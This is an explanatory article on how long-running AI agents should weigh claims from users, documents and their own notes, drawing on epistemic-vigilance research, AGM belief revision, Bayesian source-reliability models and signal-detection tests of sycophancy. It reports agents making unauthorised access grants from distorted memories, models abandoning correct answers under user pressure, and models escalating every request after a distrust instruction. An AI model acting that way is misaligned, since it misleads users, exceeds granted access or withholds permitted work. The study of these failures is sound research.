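# Epistemic vigilance and persuadability in long-running AI agents

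## What epistemic vigilance is and why long-running agents need it

Epistemic vigilance is the ability to judge the source and content of a message, to accept good information and reject bad. The term comes from research on human communication, but researchers now also apply it to long-horizon agents. These are AI systems in which a large language model pursues a task over many steps, using tools and drawing on earlier text or notes it has kept. Such an agent takes in claims from its user, web pages, other programs and its own notes, and its next step depends on which claims it accepts.

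Suppose a purchasing manager asks a research agent which of four firms could deliver a pump part by the summer. The agent reads in a well-laid-out market report, full of exact figures, that one firm doubled its output in March. This is false. The manager visited the factory last week, and she tells the agent that the second production line never opened. The agent repeats the report's claim, and she insists that it is wrong. A good agent would end up using her correction in its answer.

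If the line is instead running and the manager has confused two factories, the agent should keep the figure, even though every word it has read so far could be the same. A fixed rule such as "documents outrank users", or its reverse, gets one of these two cases wrong. The agent has to look for something that differs between them, perhaps a company filing, the date of the market report, or what the manager can say about the building she walked through.

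### Source and content

The work on agents borrows its account of vigilance from *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), which starts from a conflict of interest. Listeners want true and relevant information, but speakers want to produce some effect in the listener, and a falsehood sometimes does that better than the truth. Listeners with no defence would soon lose more from communication than they gained. *Epistemic Vigilance* argues that since people clearly do keep benefiting from communication, they must be able to adjust their trust well enough to benefit on average.

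Part of that adjustment concerns the source. A reliable informant is competent, meaning that she has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning that she intends to share it with this audience. Both can change with the topic and the occasion. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, Joan is a good guide to Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. The manager's competence rests on her visit, and she has little reason to mislead an agent that is working for her. The agent may know nothing about the publisher of the market report. Judging each informant this carefully takes effort, so people often rely on general impressions, which they form quickly. In an experiment that Sperber and colleagues describe, ratings of how trustworthy a face looked after a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. An agent could rely on tidy layout and an assured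 tone in the same way, though both are easy to fake.

Vigilance toward content means checking whether a message fits what you already know. A few messages, such as a logical proof or a flat contradiction, can be accepted or rejected on their content alone. You compare the rest with the small part of your knowledge that came to mind as you understood them. If the two clash, the result depends on how much you trust the speaker and how sure you are of your own belief. You ignore a drunk in the street who reports a white elephant around the corner, but you drop your guess that Gil is 23 when he tells you he is 29. The hard case is when a trusted speaker contradicts a belief you are sure of, because you must then lower your confidence in one or the other. Formal theories of belief change are attempts to work out which.

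Vigilance is different from distrust. Sperber and colleagues call it the opposite of blind trust and compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people are comfortable among strangers because everyone pays some attention to where the others are going. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to language models, where a vigilant agent accepts valid corrections and resists manipulation. An agent that ignored its users would pass a test of resistance but still send the manager a wrong answer. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about agents that act on a user's behalf. Much of what these agents read comes from people with something to gain, and when honest and deceptive sources are mixed, neither trusting everything nor dismissing everything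 works.

### The dispute over human gullibility

Psychologists disagree about how much of this checking people do. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues argue that people believe a statement as soon as they understand it, and that disbelieving it takes a further step that requires effort. In their best-known experiment, participants read statements about Hopi words ("A Monishna is a star"), each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal later tended to remember false statements as true. *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993) found that people who read false information about a criminal defendant while under mental load let it influence the sentence they chose.

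Levine's *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* builds on Gilbert. In Levine's view, people believe others unless something triggers suspicion, and without a trigger, doubting does not even occur to them. He thinks this is mostly good, because communication could not function otherwise and most people are honest most of the time.

Critics reply that participants had no reason to care whether the Hopi statements were true, since nothing follows from learning that "A Monishna is a star" is false. Sperber and colleagues point to a later experiment with the same design that used statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic acceptance disappeared. In *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019) repeated the Hopi study with claims about the real world. When the claims were plausible, participants mistook false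 ones for true more often than the reverse, but when the claims were implausible, they more often mistook true ones for false. Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, goes further in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), arguing that people have sophisticated mechanisms of "open vigilance", which lead them to reject messages that conflict with what they already think.

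Large samples do not quite settle whether people believe what they are told by default. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled experiments with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by a wide margin (1.12 standard deviations), and they were somewhat better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news. But these studies asked people to rate accuracy, which in Levine's theory might itself trigger suspicion. The findings in *Illusory implications* (Mikell and Powell, 2025) are closer to Gilbert's view. After people encountered a statement in passing, their ratings of other statements that it implied or ruled out also shifted.

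Levine's defence of trust depends on how honest the surroundings are, so it may hold for talk between colleagues but fail for web pages written to sell something. Sperber and colleagues add that speakers are honest partly because listeners are vigilant, which leaves fewer situations where lying benefits the speaker. If so, an agent that accepts whatever it finds would give people a new reason to write falsehoods for agents to find.

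### How a claim travels through a long-running agent

An agent's background knowledge is stored in its model's weights, which are numbers set during training that normally stay fixed while the agent runs. The weights keep no usable record of which text each fact came from, and they contain nothing about events after the training data ends. In the pump case, the agent cannot use them to find out what happened in March.

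A model gets any information that isn't in its weights through its context window, the text it can process at one time. The harness, the program that manages the model's prompts, tools, memory and steps, assembles this text from the user's messages, search results, documents and the model's own earlier output. In-context persuadability is the extent to which this text changes the model's answers or actions while its weights stay the same. Some persuadability is plainly desirable, because without it an agent couldn't make use of search results.

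Long tasks produce more text than fits in a model's context window. An agent's history can span days to months, and *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) explains that feeding all the raw logs back in is expensive and sometimes fails, because how well a model uses a passage in a long input depends on the passage's position. So the harness replaces old text with summaries, or saves notes in an outside store and retrieves the few that seem relevant. The false output figure might enter as a search result, be copied into the agent's notes, pass into a summary at the end of the day and come back a week later as a remembered fact.

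Each rewrite can remove provenance, the record of where a claim came from and which other claims share its origin. *MGMem* (Huang, Tong and Xia, 2026) calls this practice "provenance-erasing" because the model that answers the question sees new prose in place of the original turn. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a store keeps everything as plain text, what the agent observed, what it inferred and what somebody told it all look alike on retrieval. An agent asked how many screenplays Joanna has written may count several mentions of one screenplay as several screenplays.

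The philosopher Tyler Burge, whom Sperber and colleagues discuss, says that language, through testimony, preserves content between people as memory does within one person. An agent's memory often fails to preserve content. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that use a language model to turn conversation into stored facts. When the conversation included a remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion to administrator, both products always turned it into a flat statement about Alice's clearance. A control store that kept each turn word for word never did this.

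The lost hedge then changed what agents did. Kwon's agents decided requests for access to a system on which Alice was only a viewer. When the prompt stated without qualification that she was an administrator, all five models made unauthorised grants on 81% of requests. Adding that "a user states" this made a large difference only to Claude Haiku 4.5, whose rate fell to 47%. With the wording "rumor has it", four of the five models made no unauthorised grants. These were small hand-built scenarios and the models are no longer the strongest, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The rewriting itself is easy to check for on any system by comparing what went into the store with what came out.

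A memory can also go beyond its evidence without anyone planting false information. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) reports an audit that checked agents' memories against the full history available when they were written. Of the memories that looked unsupported from their own citations, nearly 60% had support elsewhere in that history, which suggests that much of the problem is poor record-keeping. Even so, 17–21% remained unsupported. One cause is composition, in which an agent combines several true facts into a stronger claim than the history supports.

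Sperber and colleagues' rule for human hearsay also applies to long-running agents. Confidence in an original source should fall as the chain of people passing on its message grows longer, and agreement among many people should count for more only if they reached their views independently. Summarising can lead an agent to break both parts of this rule. A claim can sound more certain each time it is summarised, and three notes derived from one market report can look like three independent sources.

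### Two opposite errors

An agent can give way too easily or refuse a correction it should accept. Giving up one's own answer for the one a user urges is usually called concession, and whether it is a mistake depends on who was right. If 100 users challenge an agent's answers and half of them are right, an agent that always concedes makes 50 errors by abandoning correct answers, and one that never concedes makes 50 by keeping wrong ones. If 90 of the users were right, the first agent would make only 10 errors and the second 90, though neither agent's judgement would have changed. A test in which the user is always wrong would favour the agent that never concedes, even if it can't tell good corrections from bad ones.

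Reducing one error tends to increase the other because a single threshold often governs both. The agent can be modeled as conceding whenever its confidence that the user is right passes this threshold. Raising the threshold makes it resist more mistaken users, but also more correct ones. When Basta and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to revise its answers only on grounds that survive re-examination, it conceded less both to users who were wrong and to users who were right. To reduce both errors, the agent has to get better at telling correct users from mistaken ones.

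Kwon found the same problem with stored notes. An instruction not to trust the remembered clearance eliminated wrong grants on every model. But when Kwon repeated the test with a correct memory, every model given that instruction escalated every request instead of deciding it. Giving the agent a directory where it could look up the clearance restored good decisions.

One error can also lead to the other. Vigilance toward content means checking new claims against what the agent already believes, so a falsehood accepted early becomes part of the standard for judging later claims. Once the false output figure is in the agent's notes, the manager's true correction conflicts with them. An observer who saw only that last exchange would call the agent stubborn, but its original mistake was believing the market report too readily. Which error is worse depends on the job. Wrongly giving a stranger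 access to an account is usually worse than making a genuine customer wait, but a research agent that nobody can correct will keep building on its mistakes.

### "Belief" as applied to a model

We can speak of what an agent believes without implying that a model has beliefs in the way a person does. A stated belief is what a model says it holds true, as an answer or a probability. An action belief is what its choices imply it holds true. If the agent tells the manager that it accepts her correction but then ranks the firm as though output had doubled, its stated and action beliefs differ. Jiayi Geng describes this kind of mismatch in AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), where a model that has been reading or conversing at length can deny that its position has changed while its decisions and tool use suggest that it has.

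According to *A cognitive account of belief*, when people's behaviour conflicts with their words, the behaviour is probably better evidence of what they believe. This is less clear for an agent working under instructions. A customer-service agent that refuses to change an account may be following a policy, whether or not it believes the user's story. Testers therefore need to measure both stated beliefs and behaviour, and agreement with a single sentence is weak evidence of either. Mikell and Powell point out that a real belief implies other beliefs and guides decisions. In the pump case, testers would check whether an agent that accepts that the second line never opened also revises the delivery date it had calculated from the doubled output.

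Some researchers also look for beliefs inside the model, for example by training a small classifier on its internal activity to separate statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false. A successful classifier shows that a pattern in this activity correlates with truth, but not that the model uses the pattern when it reasons and acts. Until researchers have tested this in a given model, they have much weaker grounds for calling its internal states "beliefs" than for describing its answers or choices that way.

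## How a belief should change when someone makes a claim

Two theories describe how a rational agent would settle a conflict between a new claim and what it already believes. Belief revision, a branch of logic, treats beliefs as sentences that an agent either accepts or doesn't, and has rules for which to drop when they conflict. Bayesian probability theory assigns each claim a probability and has a rule for how much new evidence should change it. Testers need a standard like these to judge whether an agent changed its mind too easily, rather than relying on an impression.

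### The AGM theory

Most work on belief revision starts from AGM, a framework named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that includes everything that follows logically from its members. No real agent works out all those consequences, so the philosopher Isaac Levi reads K as what an agent is committed to believing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains. This reading suits testing: if an agent accepts that a factory's second production line never opened, a tester can hold it to what that implies for the delivery date, even if the agent hasn't worked that out yet.

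The theory has three operations. Expansion, K + p, adds a sentence p to the set K and removes nothing. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and adds nothing. Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever must be removed to keep the set consistent.

Suppose the purchasing manager's agent has read that a firm's output doubled in March, and believes that output could double only if the second line was running. It is then committed to believing that the line was running. The manager now says the line never opened. Expansion would leave the agent with a contradiction, from which every sentence follows in classical logic. Contraction has to remove "the line was running" and at least one of the two beliefs that imply it. Revision does this contraction first and then adds the manager's claim. In symbols, K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p, where ¬p is the negation of p.

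Logic alone doesn't determine which of the two beliefs the agent should drop. AGM assumes that the agent can rank its beliefs by how much each is worth keeping, and general rules usually rank above single facts because they explain more. Here the agent would keep the rule about what the second line makes possible and give up the March figure. Logicians call this ranking "epistemic entrenchment", which is different from the bias also called entrenchment, in which an agent moves toward what it already believed. Almeida and Casals (2026) point out in *From Doyle to AGM* that AGM gives little guidance on where the ranking should come from.

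Six basic postulates constrain revision, and some of them can be used directly as tests. Extensionality requires logically equivalent inputs to have the same effect, so a correction should work equally well however the user phrases it. Vacuity requires the agent to keep all its beliefs when an input contradicts none of them. But an agent could satisfy all six postulates and still discard everything else it believed whenever an input contradicted one of its beliefs. Such an agent would have forgotten which four firms it was comparing after the manager's correction. To prevent this, some later theories allow a revision to change only beliefs relevant to the input.

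### Why a vigilant agent can't accept everything new

The most disputed of the six is the success postulate, which requires p to be in K ∗ p. This means the agent ends up believing any input it receives.

For an agent that reads web pages, this lets whoever it heard from last decide what it believes. After reading the market report, the agent would believe that the line was running. After hearing from the manager, it would believe that the line had never opened, and after opening the report again, it would go back to believing that the line was running. Almeida and Casals find it odd that new information overrides even well-established beliefs but loses this priority as soon as it joins the belief set. One of Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl's postulates for repeated revision goes further, requiring that if a second input contradicts the first, the result be the same as if the first had never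 arrived.

A defender of AGM could reply that p stands for something the agent has already decided to accept. Or the agent could revise by "the manager said that the line never opened", which is safe to accept because she did say it. Either reply makes the success postulate harmless, but leaves AGM with no account of how the agent gets from "she said it" to "it is true", the step where all the vigilance has to happen.

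Logicians have developed "non-prioritized" forms of revision, in which the agent may reject the input. In Makinson's screened revision, the agent protects a core of beliefs and rejects any input that conflicts with them. In credibility-limited revision, which Sven Ove Hansson, Eduardo Fermé and colleagues proposed in 2001, the agent revises as usual if the input belongs to a set of credible sentences and otherwise changes nothing. This replaces the success postulate with a weaker one that *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces* (2024) calls relative success, which requires the agent either to accept the input or to keep the beliefs it had. In selective revision, the agent can also accept part of a claim, for instance that output rose in March but not that it doubled.

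An agent can also respond to a claim by doubting what it already believes, without accepting the claim. *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (Garapa, Fermé and Reis, 2023) studies an operator with two levels of credibility. The agent adopts an input at the higher level, but for one at the lower level it only gives up whatever contradicts the input. In the pump case, the agent would drop the March figure, list the firm's output as unknown and perhaps look for a company filing. A test that recorded only whether the agent agreed with the manager would count this sensible response as stubbornness.

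Someone has to supply these operators with a set of credible sentences. The set takes no account of who is speaking, so "The second line never opened" is either in it or not, whether it comes from the manager or from an anonymous forum post. A fixed set can also make an agent dogmatic. Under one condition that Garapa and colleagues discuss, if a sentence isn't credible, its negation survives revision by any sentence that is. If the manager's claim fell outside the set, no filing or photograph could persuade the agent that she was right until the set changed.

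### Correcting a mistake or recording a change

So far the new claim and the old belief have been about the same moment. Often the claim is instead about a later change in the world, and logicians reserve the word "update" for that case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which you know that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If someone tells you that there is a book, you revise your belief and conclude that there is no magazine. If someone tells you that a book has since been put there, you update your belief, but you can't conclude anything about the magazine.

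The manager's sentence "the second line isn't running" is ambiguous in the same way. She may mean that it never ran and the March figure was false, or that it closed last week. If it never ran, the agent should redo every calculation that used the figure and trust the market report less. If it closed last week, the March figure can stay and only the forecast has to change. An agent that mistakes the closure for a correction will discard an accurate figure and wrongly distrust the report it came from. An agent that makes the opposite mistake will keep a false figure in its notes as if it had once been true.

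Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon suggested attaching a time to each sentence, so that the agent can believe both "the line was running in March" and "the line was not running in June" without conflict. It would be useful for an agent's notes to record both when the claim is supposed to have been true and when the agent learned it. If the manager's remark doesn't make the first date clear, the agent can ask her.

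### Keeping track of what supports each belief

Two agents can hold the same beliefs and still be right to react differently to the same news. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob expects her to vote for it because he believes she will vote with her party. When they learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it, but Bob now expects her to vote against it. Nobody could predict this difference from a list of their conclusions, and an agent whose notes contain only conclusions similarly can't tell from them which others to revise when one turns out to be false.

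AGM doesn't record where a belief came from, which Almeida and Casals count among its limitations. This can cause errors under recovery, one of AGM's postulates for contraction, which requires that if you remove a belief and then add it back, you regain everything you lost. Suppose you read in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells you that the book is a novel, so you stop believing that she had any children. Later a reliable source tells you that she did have a child. Recovery would make you believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although your only reason for believing that was the novel.

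Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979 already avoided this. It stores each belief with its justifications, meaning the other beliefs it rests on. When a belief loses its last justification, the system drops it and checks everything that depended on it. In the pump case, the market report supports the March figure, and the figure supports a summer delivery date. If the agent withdraws the report, the system drops both the figure and the date, unless a company filing also supports the figure. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) likewise distinguish, for language models, between withdrawing a claim and asserting that it is false, and they note that other evidence may still support a conclusion.

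The system keeps an agent's beliefs in line with its recorded reasons but, despite its name, doesn't check whether any of them are true. It therefore depends on the record being complete. If citations were as incomplete as those in the *Memory Is a Derivation* audit, it would discard many memories that had support elsewhere in the agent's history. Language models add a difficulty Doyle's program didn't have, because a model can cite a source that played no part in its answer. Also, a justification in this system either holds or fails, so a rumour can support a belief as firmly as an audited account.

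### A source of unknown reliability

Probability theory can represent the difference between a rumour and an audited account. It can also represent a common situation for agents, where they don't know how reliable a source is and have to judge it partly by what it tells them. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann developed a widely used model of this situation. They applied such models to scientific tests in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments* (2002), and later used the same approach for witnesses.

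*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) describes a basic model in which a source is either reliable and always reports the truth, or unreliable and answers at random. The agent doesn't know which kind of source it has. It starts with a probability that the claim is true and a probability that the source is reliable, and updates both after receiving the report.

Suppose an unfamiliar website asserts that a firm has doubled its output. The agent gives such claims a prior probability of 0.1, meaning its probability before it hears the report. It thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the site is reliable, and that an unreliable site would assert the claim half the time whatever the truth. Imagine 1,000 such cases:

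| | Reliable site | Unreliable site |
|---|---|---|
| Claim true (100 cases) | 50 cases, 50 assertions | 50 cases, 25 assertions |
| Claim false (900 cases) | 450 cases, no assertions | 450 cases, 225 assertions |

The site asserts the claim in 300 cases. The claim is true in 75 of them, so the agent's belief should rise from 0.1 to 0.25. The site is reliable in only 50 of them, so its trust in the site should fall from 0.5 to about 0.17. With h for the prior, r for the chance that the source is reliable and a for the chance that an unreliable source asserts the claim, the general formulas are:

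New belief = h(r + (1 − r)a) / (hr + (1 − r)a)

New trust = hr / (hr + (1 − r)a)

The agent trusts the site less after it makes an improbable claim, because unreliable sites are more likely to make such claims. The agent still becomes more confident that the claim is true, because some sites that make improbable claims are right. Merdes and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that ordinary people do something similar in simple tasks.

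The value of a lets the model represent some kinds of bias. If the site belongs to the firm and would claim higher output whether or not it was true, a is 1, and the same assertion raises the probability of the claim only to 0.18. An admission that output had not doubled would be much more informative, because in this model only a reliable site would make it. But the basic model cannot represent a source that systematically says the opposite of the truth. Erik Olsson's rival model can, because it lets reliability range from always right to always wrong.

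Judging a source by whether it agrees with you is risky when you are mistaken. An agent that has already accepted the false market report will doubt the manager's correction and trust her less, so her next correction will have less effect. Merdes and colleagues compared the two models in simulations and concluded that neither solves this bootstrapping problem. They contrast judging a source by agreement with checking its past statements against known outcomes. An agent could do some of this checking by looking up a few of the source's easily verified claims before relying on it for one that is hard to verify.

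Their analysis also gives a reason to keep the reports as well as the latest scores. Suppose the website asserts the claim on Monday and denies it on Tuesday. In the Bovens–Hartmann model a reliable source never errs, so a source that contradicts itself must be unreliable, and belief in the claim should return to 0.1. But if the agent saved only two numbers on Monday, 0.25 for the claim and 0.17 for the site, and started from them on Tuesday, its belief in the claim would end at 0.19, or at 0.15 if the denial had come first. The order matters because the first report makes the claim and the site's reliability depend on each other, and two separate numbers don't record that link. After an assertion, for example, the site is more likely to be reliable if the claim is true. A harness that replaces old text with summaries can lose this link too.

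### Copies and independent reports

The model also shows how much independence matters. In the worked example, a site asserts the claim with probability 0.75 if it is true and 0.25 if it is false, so each independent report multiplies the odds by three. Five websites asserting the claim independently turn odds of 1 to 9 into odds of 27 to 1, a probability of about 0.96. Trust in each site also recovers, to about 0.64, because the other four made the same claim.

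If four of the sites copied the first, they add no evidence, and the claim's probability is still 0.25. An agent that counts the copies as independent reports will be almost certain of a claim that is probably false.

| What the agent has read | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| One report | 0.25 |
| Five copies of one report | 0.25 |
| Five reports, with a 10% prior chance that all share one origin | 0.55 |
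| Five independent reports | 0.96 |

Even a small suspicion of copying makes a large difference. If the agent starts with a 10% chance that all five reports have one origin, its belief in the claim should end at only 0.55. Five independent sites would rarely agree on something so improbable, whereas five copies always agree, so the agreement is evidence of copying and should raise the agent's estimate of the chance of a common origin from 10% to 58%.

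An agent that asks the same source repeatedly can become too confident. If one site asserted the claim five times and the agent applied the model to all five answers at once, belief would rise to 0.79. The model assumes that an unreliable source answers at random each time, so it treats five identical answers as a sign of reliability. But a website with a mistake on it will show the same mistake every time. Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, criticises Bovens and Hartmann's model for treating unreliable sources as randomizers and for its narrow treatment of independence. Real sources are often partly independent, for example when two journalists interview different people but start from the same press release.

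Independent agreement can be most convincing when the claim is least likely. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter in Bovens and Hartmann's book *Bayesian Epistemology*, calls this "too odd not to be true" reasoning. Suppose two strangers each name the firm that won a contract. Each has a 0.5 chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one picks a firm at random. With two equally likely firms, the probability that the named firm won is 0.75 after one report and 0.9 after two matching reports. With 100 equally likely firms, it is only about 0.5 after one report but 0.99 after two matching reports, because two people guessing at random would hardly ever pick the same firm. However, copying also produces matching odd details. If an agent finds two web articles that both give a firm's output as 41,370 pumps, it needs to know where the figure came from to tell whether both articles drew on the same accurate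 records or one was copied from the other.

### Why a change of mind should be unpredictable

A rational agent can expect its belief to change, but it can't expect the belief to rise or fall on average. This is called the martingale property. Before the website in the earlier example answers, there is a 0.3 chance that it will assert the claim, which would raise the agent's belief to 0.25, and a 0.7 chance that it will deny the claim, which would lower the belief to about 0.036. The average is 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.036 ≈ 0.1, the same as the agent's starting belief.

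The 1,000 cases show why. The claim is true in 100 of them, 75 where the website asserts it and 25 where the website denies it, and sorting the cases by the website's answer can't change that total. The same argument works for any evidence. If you multiply the probability of each possible result by the belief it would produce, then add up the products, you get the prior. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) states this property as a rule that the expected change in belief is zero for every starting belief.

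So if an agent expects that a day of reading will make it more confident that the second line is open, either it already has reason to be more confident or it expects to read in a biased way. The property doesn't rule out large changes, or a long run of changes in one direction. It applies only to what the agent itself can predict. An observer who knew that the claim was true would expect the agent's belief to rise to about 0.2 on average.

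He and colleagues use this property to test models, with a Martingale Score that measures how well a model's starting belief predicts how that belief will change. The test is useful partly because the tester doesn't need to know the right answers. But an agent that never changed its mind would also satisfy the property, so a good result doesn't show that the agent learns from evidence. A bad result may come from the agent's starting beliefs rather than from how it updates them. If an agent starts out overconfident and then reads good evidence, its beliefs will move predictably toward the middle.

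### What the theories leave out

AGM has no degrees of belief, so an agent that follows it can accept the March figure, reject it or suspend judgement, but can't treat it as merely probable. Many agent memories work similarly. *Belief Memory* (2026) argues that storing conclusions as definite facts makes errors persist, because the agent discards the alternatives when it writes the note. The paper's system, BeliefMem, instead stores several possible conclusions with their probabilities.

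An agent that saves a claim as a fact once its probability passes some threshold, such as 0.95, will be overconfident when it combines those facts. Twenty independent claims with a probability of 0.96 each would all pass, but the chance that all twenty are true is only 0.44, so a research report that depends on all of them is more likely to be wrong than right.

Bayes' rule can't lower the probability of a claim once an agent has set it to 1, whereas AGM belief revision lets the agent give up a belief it had fully accepted. If an agent reads "output doubled" in a report and treats the sentence as certain, it can't later use Bayes' rule to learn that the sentence was false. It should treat as certain only that the report contains the sentence, and use that to estimate how likely the sentence is to be true.

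Someone has to supply the prior, the reliability of each source and the chance that one source copied another before the calculation can be done. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) shows how much the result depends on these numbers. The paper compared a Bayesian memory with "last write wins", the software equivalent of the success postulate, in which each new value overwrites the old one. The two tied on three conversations from LoCoMo, a benchmark for long-term memory, because the conversations rarely contained contradictory claims from weak sources. On a benchmark with contradictory and outdated information, the Bayesian memory did better once it had an estimate of how reliable each observation was. That estimate came from wording such as hedges, so a falsehood stated confidently could still receive a high reliability score.

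A tester can avoid some of these problems by inventing the sources. If the tester decides how often each source is right and which ones copy the others, and tells the agent, the tester can compare the agent's answer with a correct probability. A live task usually has no such probability to compare with, but some comparisons still hold without exact numbers. A fifth copy of a press release should change an agent's belief less than a first independent report, and a manager's correction should have the same effect at any time of day.

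## Testing whether an agent can tell correction from manipulation

In most early tests of how language models handle disagreement, the researcher asks a question, waits for a correct answer and then objects, for example with "Are you sure?" The score is the share of correct answers that the model abandons. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that chat models in such studies abandoned between 10% and 80% of their correct answers, depending on the model and the wording. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate.

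Because the user is always wrong, this score favours an agent that never concedes. Some later studies also measured how often a model accepted a valid correction. But they reported this rate separately from the rate of conceding to a wrong user, as Basta and colleagues point out, and both rates fall if a model simply concedes less often.

A model can also look resistant to pressure merely because it is overconfident. Yao and colleagues found that a model changes its answer only if the user's claim outweighs the lead its own answer started with. The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant made those leads two to twenty times larger. When a wrong suggestion stood next to the question, the assistants changed their answers less often than the raw models, although the suggestion influenced them at least as much. Large leads also protect wrong answers from correction.

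### Sensitivity and bias

A better test challenges the agent both where it is right and where it is wrong, with identical messages. On questions it answered correctly, the user urges a wrong answer, and on questions it got wrong, the user urges the correct one. This gives two rates: H, the share of challenges in which the agent concedes to a user who is right, and F, the share in which it concedes to a user who is wrong. Signal detection theory, a method for studying decisions made under uncertainty, turns them into two more useful numbers:

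d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.85) is 1.04 and z(0.25) is −0.67.

Under the formulas' assumptions, the agent still concedes when its conviction that the user is right passes a single threshold, but that conviction varies from one challenge to the next. Its distribution is a bell curve with the same width whether the user is right or wrong, but centred higher when the user is right. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations, so an agent that can't tell users who are right from users who are wrong has a d′ of 0. Response bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. It is negative if the agent concedes readily and positive if it is reluctant to concede.

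Suppose agent A concedes to 85% of the users who are right and 25% of those who are wrong. Its d′ is 1.04 + 0.67 = 1.71, and its c is −½ × (1.04 − 0.67), or about −0.18. The table compares agent A with two other agents. Its last column assumes that half of the 200 challenges are correct.

| Agent | H (user right) | F (user wrong) | d′ | c | Errors in 200 challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.25 | 1.71 | −0.18 | 40 |
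| B | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −1.24 | 85 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 1.24 | 85 |

B would score highest on a test of openness to correction, and C on a test of resistance to pressure. But B and C are equally bad at telling the users apart, and A makes less than half as many errors as either.

A strongly negative or positive c isn't a fault in itself, because the best threshold depends on who the users are and what mistakes cost. If p is the share of challenges in which the user is right, and a wrong concession costs k times as much as a wrong refusal, the best value is:

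c = ln[k(1 − p)/p] / d′

For agent A, the best c is 0 if half the challenges are correct and both mistakes are equally harmful. It falls to −1.28 if 90% of the challenges are correct. If 90% are correct but a wrong concession is 100 times as harmful as the other mistake, because it gives a stranger access to an account, the best c rises to 1.41.

### Seven models under the same pressure

Basta and colleagues ran this test on seven models from four companies. They asked each model roughly 1,860 questions in law, health, business, computer science, natural science and mathematics, four times each, and kept only the questions it answered the same way every time. This excluded questions whose answers might have changed without any pressure, which were 14% of the total for the steadiest model and 33% for the least steady. From the remaining questions, they used up to 150 that the model consistently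 got right and up to 150 that it consistently got wrong.

In most of the messages, the user rejected the agent's answer, gave a cue and asked it to change to a particular answer. The cue might be a claim of authority, such as "I'm a licensed professional in this field", or the name of a textbook. In the plain disagreement condition, the user gave neither, but sometimes stated an identity such as "manager". The pressure in these conditions grew over three turns. In the study's "persistence" condition, the user just repeated "No, the answer is X" up to five times. None of the messages contained an argument.

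As a control, the researchers asked the agent to double-check its answer without suggesting another. This changed 0–21% of correct answers and 3–40% of incorrect ones, depending on the model. Every kind of pressure changed more answers than this in every model, so rechecking alone can't explain the concessions.

| Model | Plain disagreement: F | H | d′ | Citation: F | H | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
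| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 0.03 | 0.40 | 1.63 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 1.58 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.04 | 0.46 | 1.64 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.93 | −0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.99 | 0.99 | – | 0.96 | 0.98 | – |

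Only the two GPT-6 models discriminated well, with a d′ of 1.5 to 1.8 under every kind of pressure. DeepSeek and the Ministral models corrected at least 79% of their errors, but also gave up more than half of their correct answers. Llama conceded in almost every case, although it is far larger than the Ministral models. Its d′ can't be estimated reliably, because the z-score of a concession rate changes steeply near 100%. With 150 questions, two fewer concessions can shift the z-score by almost 0.6.

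Users who were right and users who were wrong sent the same words, so an agent could tell them apart mainly by reworking the question. The d′ in this study therefore measures how well an agent checks its own work. When a purchasing manager reports what she saw at a factory, the agent can't rework a question to check her claim, so it has to judge how reliable she is as a witness. An agent could do well on the benchmark questions and still misjudge her report.

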